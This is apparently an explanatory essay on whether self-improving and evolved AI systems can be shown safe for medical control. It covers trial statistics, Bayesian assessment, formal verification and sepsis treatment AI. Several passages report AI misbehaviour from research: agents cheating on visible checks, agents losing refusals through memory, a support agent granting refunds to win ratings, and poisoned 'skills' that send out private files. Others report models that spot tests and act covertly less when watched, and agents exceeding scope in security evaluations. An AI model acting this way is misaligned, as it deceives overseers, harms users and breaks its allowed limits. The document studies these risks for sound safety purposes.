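Hiding the evaluation helps, since the agents cheated more often when they could see the checking functions, but this case shows that it isn't enough. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that such systems can game a fixed criterion, and proposes evolving the evaluators too. A new evaluator takes over only if it passes a check against known correct answers. That is practical for code, where tests can show whether it works, but a hospital may not know for weeks whether a treatment decision was right.

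The Darwin Gödel Machine makes its changes between tasks, when someone could inspect them. But the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a software agent, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while working.

### Agents that learn from their own work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of how self-improvement affects safety. It looks for "misevolution", self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended, along four routes. An agent can retrain its model, add to its memory, acquire tools, or reorganise its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows. The table gives one result for each route, and higher figures are safer.

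| Route | Measure | Before | After | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Refusals to adopt software containing malicious code | No comparison | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The model in the first row belongs to the Absolute-Zero family, whose models generate coding problems and train on solving them. Every self-trained model that Shao and colleagues tested with harmful requests had become less safe. They tested two of these models every ten steps over 200 training steps and found that safety declined gradually. None of the training data was explicitly harmful. An agent trained to operate a computer also began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

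When an agent improves through memory, the model's weights don't change. One coding agent spent three rounds fixing software problems and saving lessons from the work. With those lessons in its prompt, it refused only 54.4% of requests for malicious code and completed 20.6% of them, up from 0.6%.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent sees a history of past actions and the feedback they received, then answers a new request. In one medical case, the agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose actions that had worked well in the past but harmed the user or the business, and they never did so without the histories.

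Memory can also change an agent's behaviour abruptly. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's safety stayed stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began treating refunds as a way to get good ratings.

For tools, the researchers gave each agent a harmless task in which it could build a tool, then a similar task where security mattered. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. The table's figure comes from a different test, which used 371 pieces of software containing hidden malicious code, and is the result for the best of six models. This is the weakest evidence about self-modification, because any agent that installs software from the internet runs the same risk, even if it never changes itself in any other way.

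The workflow result is harder to anticipate because nothing about the workflow looks dangerous. After 20 rounds of optimisation for coding tasks, the best workflow made three separate attempts at each task and combined them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and when the request is for malicious code, a more detailed answer can also be more harmful.

Most of the mitigations were a sentence or two in the prompt, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. They helped, but none restored the earlier level of safety where there was one to compare with. For tools that agents build themselves, Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool for flaws and having another model check it again before reuse, though they didn't test this.

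These results are relevant even to a ventilator controller, which has no need to refuse requests for malicious code, because the agents' refusals declined as their coding improved, and nothing in the process measured refusals. Yudkowsky predicted something close to this for his chess AI, but the cause can be different because an agent that accumulates memories isn't breeding or losing code.

*SEABench* (2026) argues that Shao and colleagues couldn't show that self-evolution caused any particular failure, because they compared overall failure rates before and after it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had already supplied some of this evidence for the memory route. They let agents built on seven models gather experience from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful requests in web browsing and simulated housework. All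 seven became less safe in both settings. An agent built on GPT-4o, for example, carried out 37% of harmful browser requests before gathering experience and 50% afterwards.

Longer prompts can make language models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The GPT-4o agent carried out 38% of the harmful requests with the extra instructions and 51% with the memories, so the content of the memories was mostly responsible. According to Zhao and colleagues, the memories encourage agents to act because they describe how to complete tasks but not when to hold back. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests, which in intensive care could mean withholding a treatment that the patient needs.

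The effect also appears in newer models, though not in all. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 models. It isn't fully independent, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Shao works, co-published the previous edition. In the medical cases, none of the 11 models gave an unsafe answer without memories, but ten gave unsafe answers in 50% to 100% of cases once they had them. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields tested. There were only 40 cases in all, so a few answers could change these percentages a lot.

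Warnings in the prompt had inconsistent effects in the same tests. One warning cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales from 100% to zero but left them at 100% in customer service. In the medical cases, it made two models slightly worse. A manufacturer that tested the warning only in sales could have wrongly concluded that it solved the problem.

Attackers can exploit this kind of learning too. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that save useful procedures as "skills". For example, a user might ask an agent to set up a routine that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. If someone later asks for the standard setup, the agent sends the files again. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, each on a mix of malicious and harmless tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and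 15 did harm in a later session with only harmless requests.

Their remedy also worked better than the one Shao and colleagues tried. Checking each skill both when the agent saved it and when it retrieved it cut harm in the later session from 21.3% to 4.0%, with almost no loss of useful work while the agent was learning. They tested this on only one agent, and a 4% rate of harm would still be far too high for a ventilator.

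Agents can learn from experience without becoming less safe. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) had agents learn from their own failures with safety as an explicit aim, and safety improved in all six sizes of the model it tested. This fits the rest of the evidence, in which systems improve mostly on what the process measures.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during security evaluations. The agents exceeded their scope, but these incidents are not evidence of harm caused by self-modification.

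### Evolved products that work

The best-known evolved object is an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006 to test new equipment and study the Earth's magnetic field. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved the antenna, which looks like a bent paperclip. The algorithm varied the lengths and angles of the wire, and a simulator scored each shape on how well it matched the radio equipment and how much signal it sent in the required directions. An engineer probably wouldn't have drawn the resulting shape. The team didn't have to understand why the wire bent where it did, because it could build the antenna, measure it in a test chamber and compare the measurements with the mission's requirements.

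AlphaEvolve produced a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that decides which machine should take which job. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google tested it on simulated workloads, then confirmed the gain in its data centres. The rule is a few lines of arithmetic, and Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and fix it. AlphaEvolve also proposed simplifying an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and the change had to pass the usual checks that the circuit still gave correct answers.

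All these products stopped changing before anyone relied on them. Each had a measurable specification and passed checks separate from the search that produced it. The separate checks seem especially important. Feldt's aircraft controllers were also fixed programs with excellent scores, but only evidence other than the score revealed that they were useless, and Thompson's circuit worked perfectly until he changed the temperature.

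A failure in these successful projects would also have done much less harm than a failure in a ventilator or a missile battery. If the antenna had worked badly, NASA would have lost data. Nobody could have replaced it after launch, however, so the tests on the ground were very important.

After NASA's team had designed its first antenna, the mission moved to a lower orbit, and the antenna no longer met the requirements. The team changed the fitness function, evolved a new antenna, and had a prototype to test in about a month. The satellites flew with a fixed design that had passed tests for the new orbit.

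## Can testing or proof show that such a system is safe?

NASA's engineers could measure their evolved antenna, and Google's could read their evolved scheduling rule. Nobody can check a ventilator controller with a million weights so directly. Its makers would have to run it for a long time and count the failures, or prove mathematically that it can't do harm. If the permitted failure rate is very low, the trials take longer than anyone can wait, and each update puts much of the evidence from them in doubt. A proof can cover every case at once, but only for the machine and surroundings as its mathematical model describes them.

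### How long a clean trial has to run

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of *r* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). A hospital wants confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*. It should therefore make the trial long enough that a controller failing at exactly *r* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of getting through. Setting e^(−*rt*) equal to 1 − *C* gives

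*t* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

For 95% confidence, the trial has to last about three times the average gap between failures that the hospital hopes to demonstrate, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

| Target | Clean trial with one device | Clean trial with 1,000 identical devices |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 hours | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One failure in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 12 days |
| One failure in 10 million hours | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
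| One failure in 1 billion hours | 342,000 years | 342 years |

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the target in the last row, which takes about 3 billion hours of testing, as the usual limit on catastrophic failures in civil airliners. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. The limit did not cover software faults, and the guidance for certifying aircraft software set no numerical target because nobody had a trustworthy way to check one.

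By this formula, the two incubator controllers' records of 10,000 hours each without a failure are much weaker evidence of safety than they seem. At 95% confidence, each record rules out only failure rates higher than one in about 3,300 hours, or 2.6 failures a year for an incubator in constant use.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated that a statistically sound test would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with no prior opinion about the software. After seeing it run for *t*₀ hours without failure, this observer should give it a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running another *t* hours without failure. After 10,000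 such hours, the observer should therefore give it only a 50% chance of completing another 10,000.

Simulation is the obvious way to save time. If 10,000 simulated incubators each ran 1,000 times faster than real ones, they would get through 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. Butler and Finelli doubted that faster testing would help with real-time control, partly because someone also has to work out whether each answer was right. That doubt is less convincing today for a machine as simple as an incubator. But test cases must still be statistically representative of real use, as Littlewood and Strigini required. Three billion simulated hours in which no sensor ever comes loose would not show how the controller handles a loose sensor. And if an evolved controller exploits a mistake in the simulator, as Feldt's did, more hours in the same simulator would not reveal the mistake.

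Another idea is to evolve three controllers separately and let them vote. If each failed once in 10,000 hours, and their failures were independent, two would fail together in only about three hours out of every 100 million. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known experiment on this idea, in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard and cause several programs to fail at once. Controllers evolved with the same fitness function would presumably share even more weaknesses, including the missing sensor check.

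Selecting among many controllers also makes a passed test weaker evidence of safety. Suppose all fifty controllers in a population fail at exactly the unacceptable rate *r*. Each has a 5% chance of passing a 95% trial by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. An engineer who tested all fifty and reported only the winner's clean record would mislead both her readers and herself. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), on robots that improve themselves, likewise argues that repeatedly selecting updates requires statistical control of errors, and that a system that has learned from its test results needs fresh tests or a correction.

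### What an update does to the evidence

The formula assumes a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli warn in a footnote that a system whose failure rate varies would need even more testing, and they had already judged the testing intractable for a constant rate.

Consider 1,000 ventilators that share what they learn and all update once a week. Each version runs for 168 hours on each machine, or 168,000 hours in total. If nothing goes wrong, the best failure rate this supports at 95% confidence is

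*r* = 3 / 168,000 ≈ 1.8 failures per 100,000 hours

Across the fleet, that rate amounts to three failures a week. A bigger fleet supports a lower failure rate per machine, but it also has more machines that can fail, so the evidence always allows about three failures between updates. That evidence is complete only when the version is due to be replaced. If each ventilator learns separately, every version has only its own 168 hours of evidence, and the supported rate rises to 1.8 failures per *hundred* hours.

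To support a claim of one failure per billion hours with weekly updates, the manufacturer would need nearly 18 million identical ventilators. Fleets of that size exist, but the machines in them are not identical. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) cites BMW's figure of more than 10 million vehicles that receive updates remotely, across several brands, model series and types of drive. Successive updates multiply the combinations of software, and the paper calls running the tests on all of them impractical.

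A manufacturer can screen each update before it goes live. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested this on software components for robots by planting faults such as wider permissions and worse recovery from errors. Screening caught 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 good ones. When the researchers added further stages, including a trial run beside the old version and automatic rollback, no unsafe upgrade went live in six rounds. With screening alone, however, the risk builds up over time. If a system is updated weekly, one update in twenty is dangerous, and screening catches three-quarters of the dangerous ones, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is 48%. The test also used only faults that the researchers had thought of, and an evolved system may have faults that nobody has foreseen.

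### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 counts past use as evidence only if the system and the conditions were identical. This comes close to requiring developers to throw away all the old evidence when one line of code changes, which seems absurd. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, call the rule "too Draconian". They say that small changes can make a system much less reliable, but rarely do.

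Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor must state how likely she thinks every possible failure rate is before she sees the test results, which no one can honestly do. In the conservative version, she states only a few beliefs that she can defend. The calculation then uses whichever complete set of beliefs consistent with those few gives the most pessimistic answer.

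In the simplest case, she wants to show that a system fails on no more than a fraction *p* of the occasions on which it has to act. From the way its makers built it, she is already confident to degree *θ* that they met a stricter goal *ε*. The worst case puts all her confidence at exactly *ε* and all her doubt just above *p*, where a system is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch. After *n* clean runs, the odds that the system is acceptable are

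odds = [*θ* / (1 − *θ*)] × e^[(*p* − *ε*)*n*]

Salako and colleagues set *p* at one in 100 million, *θ* at 90% and *ε* at one in 10 billion. With these values, an assessor needs 75.5 million runs without a failure to raise her confidence to 95%. The same formula can be used to calculate how many runs she needs if she starts with less confidence.

| Confidence before testing | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
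|---|---|
| 90% | 75.5 million |
| 50% | 297 million |
| 10% | 519 million |

This lets us quantify developmental risk. Suppose the engineer's derivation justifies 90% confidence in her incubator controller, while nobody can justify more than 50% in the evolved one. The evolved controller then needs about four times as much failure-free testing to justify the same confidence. But an assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no tests, so someone who overrates the development process can convince herself that any system is safe.

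Comparing versions also requires a belief about how likely the new version is to be no worse than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works through an example. The assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is at least as good. Before testing, the worst case consistent with these beliefs is an expected failure rate of 11% for the new system, because it might fail every time if she is wrong on either point. Ten tests without a failure cut that to about 0.5%, and 1,000 cut it to just over 0.1%. More tests can't bring it below 0.1%, because she has no firm belief that the old system was better than that.

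So the old evidence helps a lot at first and then stops helping. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old version's estimated reliability as the starting estimate for the new one. This seemingly cautious shortcut can be too optimistic even if the new version is certainly no worse, because it leaves out the possibility that the remaining faults are just rare enough for the new tests to miss.

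Salako and colleagues considered a self-driving car moving from one city to another. They found that clean miles in the old city at first reduced the number it needed in the new one, in some cases to zero, but past a certain point more of them increased that number. The assessor's stated beliefs didn't rule out a car that was superb in the old city and bad in the new one, and a very long clean record made that combination look more likely. More evidence about an earlier version of a system therefore doesn't always help to show that a new version is safe, unless the assessor can say why the two should be good or bad together.

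The case that a self-improving AI is safe depends almost entirely on the belief that each new version is no worse than the last. Salako and colleagues suggest basing this belief on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. Bug fixes in ordinary software have a long record to draw on, but the record for agents that learn from experience is short and discouraging. The risk also accumulates with repeated updates. If each weekly update has an independent 99% chance of being no worse than the last, the chance that no update in a year makes the system worse is only 59%. A later improvement might make up for the loss, but the assessor would have to show that too.

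Engineers have long built trust in systems by improving them in small steps. Littlewood and Strigini accept this approach where the parts interact simply and each version stays in use long enough to build a convincing record. A system updated every week almost certainly fails the second condition. Littlewood and Strigini also say that some large programs reach a point where a fix is as likely to make the program worse as better.

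Learning that happens slowly enough, or within tight enough limits, can avoid much of this. If the incubator may only adjust *a* and *b* between fixed caps, the engineer can test it in advance at, say, 20 values of each. That makes 400 combinations, and learning then only moves the controller within the range they cover, so in effect she has tested one fixed system with two adjustable settings. She can't do the same with a million weights, because even two values for each would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

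Learning also breaks the usual assumption that one run doesn't affect the next, because a controller that learns from each baby treats the next one differently. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) extends the conservative method to cases where assessors doubt this assumption. The assessors still have to specify the range of possible failure patterns, which is hard for a system that rewrites itself.

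Companies often start with a small deployment and expand it as their confidence grows. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes work by Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and consider it inevitable. They use conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk as deployment expands. This is sensible for a system that stays the same, but if the system keeps changing, the company may be expanding the use of something quite different from what it first tried out.

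### Systems that notice the test

All these calculations assume that the system behaves in use as it did in the trial. Ofria's digital organisms violated that assumption without understanding anything, and language models can now violate it because they can often tell when they are being tested.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Both models and people found it easier to spot a test when the transcript showed an agent at work, which is the case that matters most for control.

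Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by withholding information it should have shared. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested than when they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

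Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's output included remarks that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent this possibility, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. In early 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's output mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further work.

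Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a system recognises trials and behaves worse outside them. Such a system would pass every trial. A clean result therefore raises the 5% slightly, because it only rules out systems that are unsafe in more ordinary ways. Even after a clean trial of 342,000 years, her confidence that the system is safe can't exceed 95%.

None of this evidence concerns small controllers. A two-number incubator controller cannot distinguish a test from normal use on a ward. A network with a million weights might conceivably respond to a quirk of the simulator, but nobody has shown this in a medical device. The concern is greatest for the language-model agents that companies now allow to rewrite their own tools and memories.

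One remedy is to feed the new controller live data from real patients, as in actual use, while a trusted controller runs the heater. But the new controller's commands aren't carried out, so the temperature doesn't respond to them, and a capable enough agent could notice this. The hospital also doesn't find out what would have happened if the heater had followed its commands.

### Machines that prove their own improvements

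Proofs are attractive for systems that change often, because a computer may be able to check a new proof in minutes, while a new trial takes years. A proof also avoids the risk that an unsafe system passes a trial by luck.

The purest version of the idea is the original Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It does its ordinary work while also searching for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function *u*. The machine replaces its code only when it finds a proof that

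E[*u* | switch to the new code now] > E[*u* | keep the old code and go on searching]

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding something better later, so the machine won't take the first small gain if it can show that waiting is worth more.

No one has built a full Gödel machine. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements can't be proved in the machine's formal system, so it has to pass up any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. For a ventilator, that limitation would be acceptable. The axioms are a more serious problem. If they don't account for sensors coming loose, a Gödel machine running the incubator could correctly prove that deleting the sensor check increases expected utility. It could then delete in one step a check that evolution takes hundreds of generations to lose.

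A deeper difficulty appears when the new code will itself act on proofs. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T and acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. Write □*S* for "T proves *S*", where *S* is the statement that some action is safe. To trust the successor without checking all its decisions in advance, the agent would like to prove

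□*S* → *S*

that is, if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. This sounds like no more than trusting one's own reasoning. But Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if T proves □*S* → *S*, then T already proves *S*. So the agent can establish this trust only for actions that it can already prove safe by itself, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor. If T could prove the same thing for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1" as well, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

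Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). The successor could use a slightly weaker system, which T can prove trustworthy, but each later successor would then need a weaker system still. An agent that started with 100 levels to spare and replaced itself every hour would run out in about four days. Researchers have since found partial solutions, including methods that replace proof with probability, but these give up the certainty of proof.

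The obstacle is less of a concern in hospitals than in theory, because it arises when an agent must verify, on its own, successors that reason as powerfully as it does. People can instead give an outside checker a stronger formal system than the agents it checks use, and never let the agents alter it. People then vouch for the checker, as they do for a ventilator's relief valve.

### What verifiers can do with neural networks

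Researchers have had more success proving facts about finished neural networks. A small example shows how this works and why it gets hard.

Suppose a network in the incubator turns the temperature error *e* into an alarm score. It has two neurons, *h*₁ = max(0, *e*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*e*), and the score is *h*₁ + *h*₂. The engineer wants a proof that the score stays below 0.7 whenever the error is within half a degree. A quick method finds that each neuron, taken separately, lies between 0 and 0.5. This shows only that the score can't exceed 1, which is too weak to prove the 0.7 limit. But the two neurons are never positive together. If the verifier treats *e* ≥ 0 and *e* < 0 as separate cases, it finds a maximum of 0.5 in both and completes the proof.

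Each neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Modern verifiers use cleverer bounds to avoid checking most of these cases separately, but no known method is fast on every network.

The standard test case, a neural version of ACAS Xu, has 300 such neurons. ACAS Xu advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks, such as that certain advice is never given in certain situations. Today's best tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can handle networks with millions of weights, but usually only for narrow claims, such as that tiny changes to one image won't change its label. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) went beyond single outputs. It proved that small neural controllers,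 trained with its method, would return simulated machines, including a pendulum and a simplified drone, to a steady state from any starting point within a region.

That last result is encouraging, and it is about as close as verification comes to what an incubator needs. If the controller is small enough and the verifier fast enough, an engineer could repeat the proof after every update and reject any version that failed. No trial could keep up with weekly changes. Such proofs are far from possible for large language models, partly because of the models' size and partly because nobody can write "gives good medical advice" as a formula.

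ACAS Xu also shows how a true proof can mislead. Most of the early proofs covered only what the network advises in a given situation, which is easier to prove than that the aircraft won't collide. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop, in which the advice changes the flight path and the new path changes the advice. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight, they found cases in which the aircraft collided.

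Rounding can also make a safety proof fail. Many verifiers treat a neural network's calculations as exact, but real computers round them. Jia and Rinard (2020) used this difference in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* to find inputs for which supposedly verified networks violated their guarantees.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Omohundro, sets out the most ambitious plan for using proof on advanced AI, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, for example that a baby's temperature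 leaves the safe range less than once in a million nights.

This has an advantage over testing because the AI itself can be completely opaque. An evolved controller with a million weights would be acceptable, whatever its history, if the verifier could bound its behaviour. Developmental risk would then matter much less than it does when an inspector can rely only on a clean record.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that formal verification can't deliver strong guarantees about the physical world. He points out that proofs concern symbols, while the threats people most fear involve biology and human behaviour, which nobody can model precisely enough. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody could collect. Supporters can reply that a safety proof doesn't need a precise model, only one that allows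 for everything that might happen. An incubator model, for example, could allow for any room temperature between 10 °C and 40 °C without predicting it. This approach works well for heat and airflow but badly for a patient's reaction to a drug, because a model that allowed for every possible reaction would rule out every treatment.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. A bridge designer allows for this difference by making the beams thicker than the equations require, but software has no obvious equivalent. They also thought that no practical problem was yet simple enough for proof to give practically complete assurance. That has changed somewhat. In 2009, Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took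 about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, and it assumes that the hardware works.

In the incubator, a verifier could prove that the skin temperature always stays between 36 °C and 37 °C, given a world model in which the sensor always measures the skin. If the sensor slips off, it measures the cooler air, the controller turns up the heat, and the baby overheats even though the proof is still correct. The specification can also leave things out, as the fitness function did.

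Somebody therefore has to check the world model by observing real incubators, and there are limits to what a record without failures can show. But with a proof, the observations test the model of the incubator rather than each new controller. If the controller changes every week and the model stays the same, evidence about the model keeps accumulating. That evidence carries over to a new controller only while it keeps the machine in conditions that earlier controllers have already visited. If a new controller heated the incubator more efficiently by running the fan at a speed no earlier version had used, its proof would be valid but would rely on a part of the model that nobody had tested.

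## What could go wrong in intensive care?

An incubator responds to heat in much the same way every night, so engineers can build and check a model of it. A patient in intensive care is far less predictable. Much of the research on AI control of treatment concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a vein to keep up the patient's blood pressure. If fluids aren't enough, the patient is in septic shock and needs vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure mainly by narrowing the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

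### Why patients are hard to control

Bedside signals are noisy. A blood pressure reading can jump because the patient coughed or someone bumped the tubing, and a blood test may be hours old by the time anyone acts on it.

Treatments also take effect at different speeds. A vasopressor works almost at once, while a sedative may need many minutes. Suppose a controller checks a patient every five minutes and raises the sedative dose whenever he still seems too alert. If the drug takes 20 minutes to work, the controller will raise the dose four times before the first increase has its full effect. The most important outcome, whether the patient survives, may not be clear for weeks.

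A dose that suits one patient may harm another. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* notes that patients respond very differently and that doctors have no universally agreed treatment for sepsis. Doctors don't even agree on what blood pressure to aim for.

An intensive care controller often has no safe state to fall back to when it fails. Norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, wears off within minutes, so stopping the pump can kill the patient. Holding the last dose is safe only until the patient's condition changes. A controller that detects its own fault can therefore do little except alert staff.

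### The AI Clinician

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time, usually by trial and error. Choosing doses this way for patients would be unethical, so researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere trained a system called the AI Clinician on hospital records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*.

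They started with 17,083 intensive care admissions, used 80% of them for training, and cut each patient's record into four-hour steps. An algorithm sorted the patients' condition at each step, described by 48 variables, into 750 states. The researchers sorted the treatments into 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. They then counted how often patients in state *s* who received action *a* moved to each other state *s*′, which gives the probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). Survival for 90 days earned +100 and death earned −100. Apart from a discount on later rewards, the value of a state is

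*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′)

so the best action is the one that leads, on average, to the most valuable next states.

The team built 500 versions, kept the one that scored best on the remaining 20% of the records, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. It scored 84.5, while the doctors who had treated those patients scored 56.9. It would have given less fluid than they did, and given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

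Those scores correspond very roughly to death rates of 8% and 22%, on a scale from −100 for certain death to +100 for certain survival. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites a similar estimate for such models, a fall in mortality from about 13% to 5%. A gain that large from adjusting two treatments deserves suspicion, just as Feldt was suspicious of his nearly perfect aircraft controllers.

The AI Clinician is a frozen system, so it doesn't learn while in use. The doubts about it concern how anyone can tell that a new way of treating patients is better before trying it.

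### Judging a new policy by old decisions

Hospital records show how patients fared under their own doctors, not how they would have fared under the AI. The usual remedy is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI would have done. Each patient's weight is

*w* = product over all steps of π_AI(*a* | *s*) / π_doctors(*a* | *s*)

where the two π terms are the probabilities that the AI and the doctors would choose the treatment the patient really received. If *G* is the patient's outcome, the estimated value of the AI's policy is Σ*wG* / Σ*w*.

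If the AI always recommends a single action, a patient's weight falls to zero the first time the doctor does something else. Suppose doctors agree with the AI 75% of the time, independently at each step. Over three days, or 18 four-hour steps, treatment would match the AI's recommendations throughout for only 0.75¹⁸ of patients, about 22 out of 3,855. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report that a real group of 3,855 sepsis patients provided as much usable evidence as "only a few dozen". *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that estimates from so few patients vary widely. Researchers can change the AI's policy by giving other actions some probability, so that a disagreement only shrinks the weight, but then they are partly evaluating a different policy.

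Even with plenty of patients, the estimate can be wrong if doctors know something that isn't in the records. Suppose 100 patients have identical records. At the bedside, a doctor can see that 20 of them are much sicker, and she gives a vasopressor only to those 20. Eight of the 20 die, though 14 would have died without the drug. Of the 80 untreated patients, four die. The records therefore show a death rate of 40% with the drug and 5% without it. Importance sampling would predict that never giving the drug would reduce deaths from 12 to five, when it would actually increase them to 18.

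Something like this seems to have happened with the AI Clinician. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that in most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that other researchers applying reinforcement learning to sepsis have seen the same thing.

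Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover with a vasopressor within one step, so the record may show normal pressure and a vasopressor together. The AI could then learn to give the drug to patients whose pressure is normal. The critics' own version of the AI recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

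Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2019) that the critics had used a different model, a much smaller group of patients, and a single example. They also said the no-drug policy scores well because its estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, and those patients are the healthiest. They argued that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

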